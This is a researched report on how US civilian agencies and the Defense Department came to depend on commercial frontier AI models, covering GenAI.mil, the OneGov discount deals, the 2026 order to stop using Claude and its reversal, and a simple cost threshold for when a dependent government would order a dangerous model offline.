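# Governments and militaries as dependent customers of frontier AI providers

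## What it means for a government to depend on an AI provider

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Since 2025, the United States government has bought access to them from developers including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Anthropic (Claude), and has used them in civilian offices, military administration and intelligence systems. The government would also have to give the order if one of these models proved dangerous and had to be taken offline.

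These two roles can conflict. An administration whose own staff rely on a model loses something when it orders the model's provider, the company that develops and supplies it, to stop. It may therefore wait longer or ask for more proof before giving that order. The strength of this effect depends on how the staff rely on the model and what the provider would have to stop doing.

Most other governments face a version of the same problem with foreign companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), citing an index from the Center for a New American Security, reports that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Almost every other state gets its frontier models through programming interfaces and cloud services.

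### How a model gets into government work

The simplest arrangement is a subscription, in which an agency pays and its staff open the model in a browser. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for commercial AI models, is a very large example. The department (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) opened the platform with Gemini in December 2025. In August 2026, it announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT. Much of the work is clerical. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave the example of a report to Congress that staff could draft in five hours instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

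An agency can also get access to a model through a cloud company from which it already rents computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that by November 2024 Amazon was deploying Claude in its government cloud, including the regions reserved for secret and top-secret work. As Michael explained, such work needs a separate cloud that only the department can use and that has no connection to other systems, so commercial data centres are unsuitable.

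On the third route, a contractor builds the model into its own software, so the agency may have no contract with the model's developer. Palantir, for example, has built commercial language models into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. According to a Pentagon official, more than 100,000 personnel use Maven.

Whichever route it takes, the software needs accreditation, the security approval required to run on a government network. The Defense Department calls this an "authority to operate" and grades systems by Impact Levels, according to how sensitive their data are. Gemini on GenAI.mil handles Level 5, which BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* explains as sensitive but unclassified information. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the paperwork is heavy enough that the department is trying out AI agents to do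 parts of it. Accreditation matters for dependence because a rival model, even one that anyone can buy, can't replace the current one on a secret network until officials have approved it there.

### Access, use and dependence

People with access to a model may never use it, and even those who use it daily may not depend on it. Official figures on GenAI.mil often blur these differences. The 3 million in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, is the number of people who may log in. Two months after the launch, the Department of War's press release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* counted one million "unique users", which includes anyone who had tried the platform once. In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that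 1.7 million people had used the platform at least once and that about half a million used it "pretty much every day", according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, which is more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform.

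Mazol's figures are the most believable of these because he separated people who had tried the platform from those who use it heavily. Michael's 1.5 million looks like a cumulative count that he described as a daily one. But even half a million daily users does not amount to operational dependence, which means that a customer's work would suffer seriously from the time a provider's model stopped until a replacement was running. Establishing such dependence would require knowing which work would stop and for how long.

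A government's dependence on an AI provider comes in large part from the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost work needed to move from one provider's model to another. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an organisation that switches may have to retrain and re-evaluate models, adapt core parts of its applications, rebuild engineering workflows and teach its staff again. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that switching is less of a problem, at least for companies that write their own software with AI. Several providers offer comparable models and the code stays portable, so changing the underlying AI costs less than replacing an ordinary business application.

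Both descriptions fit parts of the Defense Department. An employee who drafts memos with Gemini could easily switch to ChatGPT. But by April 2026, when neither ChatGPT nor Grok was yet on the platform, staff had built some 100,000 agents customised for particular tasks. To move these to another model, the department would have to test them again and perhaps rebuild them. One defence official, quoted second-hand by BGR, called GenAI.mil "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The number of users can therefore be a misleading measure of dependence, because a few hundred analysts whose targeting software runs on one accredited model may be more dependent than half a million people writing memos.

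### Four things that "shutting down a provider" can mean

Governments have several ways of stopping a model, and the bill for each lands in a different place.

| Act | Who has to stop | What the government that orders it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Own-use ban | Its own agencies | The work those agencies did with the model, until a replacement runs |
| Contractor ban | Contractors, in their government work | Time and money while contractors rebuild, plus its own access wherever the model sits inside their software |
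| Withdrawal order | Customers outside the government | Little directly if its agencies keep the model; business output and goodwill indirectly |
| General halt | One provider, or all of them | Its own access as well, and any replacement if the halt covers every provider |

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 was an own-use ban, and the June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline was a withdrawal order. A contractor ban applies to a product, while debarment, a much older tool, excludes a company from all government contracts.

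A general halt could stop providers from running models, training new ones, or both. A halt on running models would take away every agency's tools at once and leave no other provider to switch to, but agencies could keep using their existing models if only training stopped. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards are in place. A pause on development alone would leave GenAI.mil running as before, so the government's current dependence on AI is a poor explanation for official opposition to such a pause.

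### The hesitation argument as a threshold

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that a model will cause serious harm if it keeps running, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the government's own loss from stopping the model, counted until a replacement works. A government that weighs only these things stops the model when

*p* × *H* > *C*

and so the lowest probability at which it acts is

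*p\** = *C* / *H*.

With hypothetical values of 100 for *H* and 1 for *C*, the government acts once it puts the chance of harm above 1%. If its agencies have come to rely on the model and *C* has grown to 20, it acts only above 20%. A heavily dependent government therefore wouldn't act on an estimate of 10%, while a lightly dependent one would, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases and officials may read the evidence just as honestly.

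*C* depends largely on how long the agency goes without a model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it loses 0.2 units of work for each day without one. If a substitute needs 100 days for accreditation and rebuilding, *C* is 20. If a second model is already accredited and can take over in five days, *C* is 1 and the threshold falls back to 1%, even though staff use AI as much as before. Heavy use of AI therefore raises the threshold for halting every provider, but the threshold for stopping a single provider depends on how quickly another can replace it.

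The formula also has to be applied separately to each kind of shutdown. A withdrawal order that exempts the government's own agencies has a *C* near zero, so even a very dependent government might issue one readily. An own-use ban has the full *C* but averts only the harm from the government's own use. The formula also assumes that the order works. If customers move to another model with the same fault, the harm averted is smaller than *H* and the threshold is higher.

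### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the idea of dependence comes from banking, where governments rescue some banks because their collapse would hurt everyone else. In a 2024 opinion piece, *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario*, Kevin Frazier compared AI companies to these banks. He wrote that their products had become essential to large firms and their plans a focus of the national security industry, so their collapse would be unacceptable. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* gives an example from the 1770s, when Britain propped up the East India Company with subsidies and protective acts because its fall would have deprived the empire of trade and administrative capacity as well as money. According to the AI Now Institute, such protection now comes mainly from the race with China, which makes the American companies "not just too big, but too strategically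 important, to fail" and shields them from regulation.

A bailout is still a different decision from a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) names two conditions for a government rescue of the frontier AI industry after a disaster. The disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government must regard the industry as critical to the economy or national security. The industry's importance is also *C* in the hesitation argument. The size of the disaster counts against hesitating, because a harm large enough to bring a rescue afterwards is also a reason to stop the model beforehand.

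Economists have a more exact account of how a buyer gets stuck, which they call the hold-up problem. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that its owner has installed for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The next-best customer at that site would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can find excuses to push the price down almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the owner, who still does better by accepting than by leaving. The owner can also take advantage of the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available loses so much from a short delay that the owner can credibly threaten to remove the press even when the contract forbids it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian observed that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can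 wait, generally do not.

Hold-up does not require a monopoly. Many suppliers may compete before a printing press is installed, but the buyer becomes vulnerable afterwards, when moving the press is expensive. The existence of four or five good AI companies therefore does not show that an agency can leave its current one. Klein and colleagues describe two remedies, standby facilities and less specialised investments, but both cost money that a buyer with no fear of hold-up would save.

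Williamson (2009) argued in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that simple market contracts work well for generic assets, but that the case for doing the work in-house grows as specialised assets make buyer and seller dependent on each other. The Defense Department has moved the other way, from in-house models to commercial ones. Before GenAI.mil, Mazol said, about 80,000 of its people used generative AI, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. By Williamson's reasoning, buying commercial models makes sense for writing memos and job descriptions, but less sense for software that officials have tuned, tested and accredited around one provider's model.

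In hold-up theory, one party uses its leverage to get a better price or terms. The hesitation argument doesn't depend on the provider making a threat, because officials can work out the likely consequences themselves and hold back.

AI-safety researchers add that such reliance could keep growing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems take over that work, the state becomes "more reliant on AI systems and the profits they generate" and less responsive to people, much as governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their taxpayers. The paper is about citizens losing influence, and the further claim that a government would not order a shutdown is an inference from it. That inference bears on an objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*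 (2026), which finds that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside the slow loss of human control. A rising *C* would be one reason why nobody interrupts that progress.

### Reasons to doubt the simple version

A model deep inside government systems can harm the government itself, so *H* may rise along with *C*. Michael said in June that military staff still draw up target lists "independent of AI", but that AI could advise on when to strike a target, based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. A fault in that advice could kill people, unlike a badly drafted job description. If deeper use raises *C* from 1 to 20 and *H* from 100 to 400, the threshold is 5%, well below the 20% in the earlier example. Dependence raises the threshold only if *C* grows proportionally faster than *H*.

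An agency that uses a model heavily also sees its failures early and has engineers who can examine them, which should improve its estimate of *p*. As a large customer, it can demand a repair, which is less disruptive than a shutdown. But in the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a high switching cost limits what a customer can do about the faults it finds, which reduces the vendor's incentive to prevent them. A locked-in government could therefore end up with a higher *p* as well as a higher threshold. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the government can switch to another provider.

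The hardest complication is that a government may refuse to act for reasons unrelated to its own use of AI. In September 2026 Stanley rejected a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament" towards China, and President Trump has argued that China would gain from American restrictions. If *R* is the strategic loss that officials expect from a shutdown, the threshold becomes (*C* + *R*) / *H*. When *H* is 100, a government with a *C* of 1 and an *R* of 19 has the same 20% threshold as one with a *C* of 20 and no rivalry, so an outside observer would see the two behave identically.

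Governments would behave differently under each explanation. If dependence holds a government back, we would expect it, after similarly serious incidents, to treat a provider it uses heavily more gently than one it hardly uses. We would also expect it to exempt its own agencies from its orders, allow itself long phase-out periods, and act more boldly once a second model is accredited. If rivalry is the cause, the government's reluctance should extend to companies that sell it nothing, and should ease if China accepted the same limits. The government should also find it fairly easy to ban its own use of a model, since another American model can replace it. If a big customer's knowledge and bargaining power matter most, the heaviest users should be the first to find faults and get them fixed.

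Officials' statements will seldom settle which cause is at work. Stanley gave rivalry as his reason, but he also runs the office that is building these models into the department's work, and in the same remarks he called the companies' commercial dominance something to "harness" for military ends. The two causes are also hard to separate because Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the main pressures on governments to adopt AI, so *C* and *R* will tend to rise together. Comparing two American providers after similar incidents partly avoids this problem, because rivalry with China affects both in roughly the same way while the government's use of them differs.

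## The OneGov agreements: AI models for civilian agencies at a dollar or less

Civilian agencies got frontier models almost for free in 2025, and early in 2026 they had to stop using one of them at short notice. They bought the models through OneGov, a programme of government-wide discount agreements with technology companies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, began the programme in April 2025. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) lists agreements with Adobe, Microsoft, Oracle and others at discounts of up to 90%, but the discounts on AI models were much closer to 100%.

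### The 2025 offers

On 6 August 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1 for a year. OpenAI also offered staff training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Six days later, Anthropic matched the price and extended the offer to Congress and the courts, subject to their approval. According to GSA, Anthropic also promised technical help in building Claude into agencies' daily work. Google followed on 21 August with Gemini for Government at 47 cents, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

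xAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, went lower still. Their prices appear in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on 25 November 2026 ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI).

| Provider and product | Opening price per agency | Who could buy at that price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 for a year | Federal agencies | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
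| Anthropic, Claude | $1 for up to a year | All three branches of the federal government | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 for a year | Federal agencies | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 | Federal agencies | $0.42 until March 2027 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 | Federal agencies | $0.25 until March 2027 |

GSA announced a price of $1 per agency for Claude, but several later press reports give it as $1 per user. At the per-user price, an agency with 5,000 users would pay $5,000.

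Either figure is tiny next to the normal price. Before the deal, agencies could order ChatGPT Enterprise from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated offers, at $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, and one with 5,000 users would have paid

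5,000 × $191 = $955,000.

Under the new deal both paid $1, because the dollar covered everyone in the agency. An extra user cost nothing, so managers had no financial reason to limit access to only the people who needed it.

### What the companies got for their dollar

The companies didn't offer these prices for the revenue. GSA had counted a little over 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers by May 2026, and if each was for a dollar or less, the providers together took in at most about $120.

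A provider can gain a workforce that has learned its product. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop (*OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026) that the programme had "helped jump-start partnerships across dozens of federal organizations" and enabled agencies to "plan for continued use". Staff save projects, write prompts that suit one model and build small custom assistants. The agency's security office gets to know the product, and because it is on the schedule, the agency can reorder it quickly when the promotion ends.

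Critics see this as a loss leader, a product sold below cost to bring in later sales, much like an earlier free offer that Microsoft made to agencies. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued that the low price makes the deal look risk-free while the real costs "arrive later". The government's purchasing rules define this practice, "buying-in", as bidding below cost in the expectation of raising the price after the award or making up the loss on follow-on contracts. Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, warned that after 30 years a $1 deal might turn into something like the Microsoft contract that the Department of Veterans Affairs signed in April 2025, which is worth $930 million a year.

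Garland also noticed that the cheap offers generally covered the chat window but not the programming interface, which lets an agency's own software send requests to a model. An agency with access to several providers' programming interfaces can use one piece of software to switch between their models. Without that access, its staff work inside one company's product. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, called the deals "100% designed to get people locked in". His company, Ask Sage, sells agencies a rival AI platform, so he had a commercial interest in criticizing the deals.

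The missing programming interface also limited how deeply an agency could build the model into its work. According to Garland, the hardest things to move are models tuned on an agency's data, search indexes built with one company's tools and agents configured for one platform. An agency with only a chat window will create few of the first two. Tillipman thought the $1 deals might not produce much technical lock-in, but that "behavioural" lock-in, in which people stay because moving is a nuisance, had already arrived. She said she would weep if someone made her delete her own Claude account. Such habits make switching harder, but an agency head can override them with an email, which isn't enough to rebuild a tuned model.

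GSA responded to the critics by saying that agencies had asked for a trial. It quoted Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, as saying that they "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". This is plausible, because an agency learns much more about which chatbot it needs by using three for a year than by reading their sales brochures. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, also expected the trial to help with the price, since vendors would come to the renewal with figures on actual use and their own costs. But GSA's explanation doesn't really contradict the critics, because agencies can sincerely want a trial that vendors are offering as a loss leader.

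### Whether the law allows it

Ask Sage took its complaint to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. The company argued that a $1 unlimited licence broke with commercial practice, could lock agencies in and would hinder later competition. It also argued that ChatGPT Enterprise did not meet federal security requirements.

GAO never ruled on any of this. Carahsoft, a reseller, had offered ChatGPT on the schedule since June 2024, and GSA had introduced the $1 price by changing Carahsoft's price list. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) therefore treated the matter as the administration of an existing contract, which GAO does not review. GAO makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder can invoke it. Ask Sage also sells through Carahsoft, so GAO considered it a supplier, not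 a bidder. As a result, an AI company that reaches the government through the same reseller as its rival can't use this exception to challenge the rival's price, however low.

The Antideficiency Act, a much older law, limits what the government may accept for free. It generally bars agencies from signing contracts or committing funds before Congress has appropriated the money, according to Bloomberg Government's *If Big Law Works on Trump’s Tariffs, Congress Should Pay For It* (2025), which discusses law firms that reportedly worked for the Commerce Department without charge. The Act also forbids officials to accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies, so that nobody can work for an agency unasked and then press Congress for payment. GAO has long read that ban as allowing free services when the supplier agrees in writing beforehand not to claim payment.

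On that reading, the OneGov offers look fairly safe. The agency places an order, pays its dollar and owes nothing more when the year ends. The critics worry that the agency will then choose to keep paying because leaving has become hard, and the Act doesn't address that.

### What happened when the offers ran out

The three largest offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. As of August, GSA had not announced a replacement. Carahsoft told customers on its Gemini page that they would have to renew at a per-user price.

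OpenAI was the first to reach a new agreement, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and gives agencies 50% off the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure use. The agreement has no platform fee or minimum order, includes GSA's contract terms for AI, and is also open to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user a month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. That fee would have come to $180 a year, close to the old schedule price of $191. An agency may therefore pay less than it did before the promotion for a person who asks ChatGPT a few questions a week, but it could pay far more for a programmer who runs it all day.

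Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then, on 27 October, announced a 40% discount on tokens, also without a minimum. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that the discount covers the programming interface as well as the chat products, which partly meets Garland's objection. Google kept its price at 47 cents and extended the offer first to 15 November and then, two days after that date, to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

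Tillipman predicted that the leverage agencies enjoyed during the promotion would "not survive renewal". So far she has been only partly right. Agencies now pay for what they use, and a GSA official, Birgit Smeltzer, has said that prices will "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. But the providers still offered large discounts without asking for any commitment, and one of them still charges less than half a dollar. Companies that believed their customers couldn't leave would have had little reason to offer such terms. A better test of her prediction will come around the end of 2028, when the two long agreements expire and agencies have had three years to build on them.

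Paying by the token also makes budgeting difficult. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner, which finds such costs hard to predict, and a Forrester analyst, who warns that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. A percentage discount does little to solve this, because the total still depends on the list price and on how many tokens people use.

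Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expects federal use of AI to slow over eight to ten months as the introductory prices end, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. He said agencies were starting to cap how many tokens each employee may use in a day, as some companies already do. If he is right, the slowdown would be evidence against deep dependence, because agencies that couldn't do without AI would pay the higher prices rather than cut back.

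### What the adoption figures count

By September 2026, GSA had credited the AI agreements with giving about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI models and saving about $1.4 billion.

The first number measures how many people are allowed to use the tools. Smeltzer described an earlier figure, 3.4 million in May, as "availability". Garland notes that 3.4 million is somewhat more than the estimated size of the federal workforce. The count may include military personnel or contractors, or it may double-count people with access to both ChatGPT and Gemini. In any case, it can't be the number of civilian employees who use AI. OpenAI's own figure of over 1 million users is probably closer to actual use, but it also covers state and local governments.

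The savings figure is the difference between what agencies paid and what the same access would have cost at regular prices. It is accurate only if agencies would have bought all of that access without the discount, which is hard to believe. Divided evenly, $1.4 billion comes to $400 for each of the 3.5 million people. A ChatGPT licence for every one of them at the old schedule price would have cost about $670 million, less than half of the claimed saving, so GSA must be counting several products per person or more expensive ones. If an agency would have bought 500 licences but accepted 5,000 for a dollar, it saved only the price of 500.

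Anthropic's growth figures need similar care because they start from a low base. The company says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, that weekly users of Claude for Government have risen about eightfold since February 2026, and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. A year earlier the $1 offer was barely two months old, and the president banned the product in February 2026. None of these numbers shows what work would stop if a model disappeared, and the events that began on 27 February 2026 are far more informative about that.

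### The order to stop using Claude

That Friday, President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that needed to phase it out six months to do so. The cause was a dispute over military use. Anthropic said it wanted to keep safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Defense Department. The order banned use by civilian agencies as well as the military, although nobody claimed that Claude was malfunctioning in civilian offices.

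Some of them acted within hours. GSA took Anthropic off the schedule and off USAi, its platform for trying out AI models, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to all its staff in December under the $1 deal, disabled it the same day but kept users' histories. Its employees could use ChatGPT and Gemini instead.

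By Monday, 2 March, the Treasury, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also announced that they were stopping their use of Anthropic's products, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The Treasury had used Claude mainly to write software. A spokesman said that about 100 engineers had moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and were testing Grok, and that the migration had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The spokesman was unlikely to report problems with a ban that the Treasury secretary had just announced, but the claim is believable because programmers often change coding assistants.

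Thousands of State Department employees use its internal chatbot, StateChat, to summarise, draft and translate. Over that weekend the department replaced the chatbot's underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Claude's training data ended in June 2025 and GPT-4.1's in May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), so the chatbot lost 13 months of built-in knowledge. That is a real loss for diplomats, since GPT-4.1 would not know from its training who had won the 2024 American election. Staff who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them. A person with direct knowledge of StateChat told FedScoop that the episode had proved the department right to base the tool on more than one model.

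Other agencies had little to lose by dropping Claude. The Office of Personnel Management was still testing it and said its work should not suffer. The International Trade Administration, which had planned to automate research reports with Claude, said only that it no longer used the model. The Federal Communications Commission cancelled a $1 pilot on 11 March, 16 days after it began. The agencies used words like "easily" to describe the switch and gave no dollar figure for its cost.

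Agencies moved more slowly where Claude was harder to replace, and some may not have moved at all. NASA was piloting one Claude-based chatbot and planning another. Neither had an obvious substitute model, but NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs investigated possible cyberattacks with a product from another company, Andesite AI, which accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud. HHS told its divisions' technology chiefs to identify which systems depended on Anthropic but not to change anything yet.

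The full extent of such use is unclear. FedScoop found Claude or Anthropic in the AI inventories of about half of the 20 agencies it checked, and considered this an undercount because many entries don't name the model. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reports that Anthropic's head of public sector told a court that six agencies had ended their use or their contracts, and that ten more had contracts or used the tools through third parties.

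### How Claude came back

A federal judge blocked the ban on 26 March, after 27 days, and HHS staff got an email saying that they could use Claude again and would find their old conversations in place, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*. The Communications Commission waited until July to sign a new $1 contract for what was effectively the same pilot, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. GSA, whose administrator had publicly sided with the president in February, announced the 40% discount in late October.

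Not every agency switched back. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had begun moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Gemini because of the ban. In October 2026 FedScoop was still describing that transition and didn't mention a reversal. An agency that has already moved would have to migrate a second time to go back.

The rest of HHS, by contrast, moved to keep Claude. In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, the department announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition. In its notice, the department said it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment" and that only Claude could meet this need, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. Tillipman read the notice as an admission that the department had become dependent. A spokesperson later called the award a six-month bridge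 to a longer contract, needed to keep "vital" AI services running.

But HHS had switched Claude off in a day. David Timm, a lawyer who specialises in contract disputes, made that point in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. He said HHS had been "able to muddle through" the ban, presumably on other models, which weakens any claim that it can't do without Claude. More than six months of further use may have changed that, but it seems more likely that HHS exaggerated its need in the notice. An agency that wants to skip a competition has to argue that only one company will do, and any of the large providers offers the functions HHS listed, such as chat, drafting and summarising. The legal route HHS chose also implies a contract of less than $350,000, or under $60,000 a month. Tillipman's other explanation, that switching is "going to be a pain", fits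 the facts better than operational dependence does.

### How deep the dependence went

The government lost little when it stopped using one provider for ordinary office work. The administration accepted that loss over a contract dispute, so it would presumably accept it over a serious danger too. It had given itself six months to stop, but most of the civilian agencies that spoke publicly needed only a few days.

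Three circumstances made the exit easier than a later one might be. First, HHS had had Claude for less than three months and other agencies were still running pilots, so few people had built much on it. Second, the substitutes were already in place, at a total price of a few dollars. OneGov had unintentionally given agencies the standby facilities that Klein, Crawford and Alchian recommend against hold-up. Agencies now pay OpenAI by the token, so a department that moved thousands of people from Claude to ChatGPT in a weekend would have to find the money for it, although it wouldn't have to pay for both because there are no minimum orders. Third, the court stopped the ban before the six months were up, so nobody found out how hard it would have been to remove Claude from contractors' products such as the one at Veterans Affairs.

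The exit is also weak evidence of what a general halt would do. The Treasury's engineers could keep working because Codex and Gemini were still available, and HHS got by with the models it had left. If an order had stopped every provider at once, both departments would have had to do the work by hand. The loss would have depended on how much their staff relied on AI of any kind, and agencies that can switch models in a weekend may still rely on AI heavily.

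## The Defense Department's frontier AI contracts and how the models entered military systems

The civilian agencies that dropped Claude within days had mostly used it in a chat window or to write code. Dropping it was harder for the Defense Department because Claude had been on classified government networks since 2024 and had become part of the software that military analysts use. The department's own contracts with the AI companies had little to do with this integration, since they came later and were much smaller than the headlines suggested.

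### The awards of June and July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded an agreement to OpenAI in June 2025 and matching ones to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July, each worth up to $200 million. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists xAI's award under the name AIQ Phase LLC.

All four contracts are "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as a flexible but binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations on ordinary contracts. The department was paying the companies to experiment and had not yet ordered a finished product.

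*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) gives the contracts' term as two years. The official notices listed an expected completion date of July 2026, after about one year of work. The department later extended OpenAI's agreement to June 2027, according to HigherGov's public contract record *HQ08832590012*.

The ceiling is the most that the department may spend under an agreement. The obligated amount, which it has legally committed to pay, was only $1,999,998 per company at signing. Together, the four agreements committed

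4 × $1,999,998 = $7,999,992,

or about 1% of the $800 million total. The department would reach the full sum only if it took up every option, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out at the time. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI's obligated total was still about $2 million, and the maximum value on record had risen by one dollar. Anthropic's record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, also shows about $2 million, but its last update was in August 2025, so it may omit later payments. When reporters wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had lost a $200 million contract, the department had probably never committed most of that money.

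The military also paid for frontier models in other ways. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" (HigherGov, *HB00012690001*). That was more than the AI office had committed to OpenAI under the better-known award. Payments to Palantir for software that includes Claude would not appear in Anthropic's record.

The companies and the department described the work differently. The Department of War wanted prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) described its share as a pilot for administrative work, such as helping military families get health care and making purchasing data easier to read, along with some cyber defence. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies. Eight months later, the department broke with Anthropic over a similar condition because it wanted an all-lawful-purposes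 term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits.

### How a model reaches a classified network

*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's announcement of the July awards, also listed places where military staff could already use commercial models. These included an Army workspace that runs on software from Ask Sage, the company that protested against the $1 deals, and data platforms with built-in models, such as Maven. Adding a model to a product like Maven takes four steps, and a replacement model has to go through all of them.

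The first is hosting the model in one of the separate clouds that serve classified networks. Anthropic built a version of its model, Claude Gov, for national security agencies and says it runs on Amazon's infrastructure. By July 2025, Google had similar isolated systems approved for secret and top-secret data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

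The next step is accreditation. Even if officials have already approved the cloud, they still have to decide whether a particular model may run there and which data it may handle.

A contractor then integrates the model into its product, which requires formatting data so that the model handles it well and converting the answers into something the product can display. In Maven, analysts gathered and organised satellite images and drone footage, and Claude processed them to identify possible targets, according to a BBC report relayed in EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*. Analysts also used Claude's output in short briefings for senior commanders.

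Finally, users build on the model by saving prompts that work, chaining them into routines and writing code that depends on answers in a certain format. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said his team built an AI agent at Fort Campbell with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If the model behind such an agent stopped working, the task would take the unit 85 hours longer each time.

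Replacing a model becomes slow once it has been integrated into products, and slower still once users have built their own tools with it. Officials can host and accredit a rival model in advance, once for each network. But someone has to adapt and test every product and routine separately, because a different model may answer the same prompt in a different format, leave out a detail or refuse. These differences are a serious danger in a list of possible targets, though only a nuisance in a travel form.

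A single tool may be quick to rebuild. The Army took less than three months to build a chatbot that answers recruiters' policy questions, and most of its value is probably in the approved documents it draws on, which would work with another model. Replacing all the tools is harder because there are so many and nobody has a full list of them. Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", while about a tenth of the classified work had not yet moved. This is probably because Palantir can change the model once for all of Maven's users, whereas small teams have to fix their own tools one at a time.

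### Why Claude had no rival there

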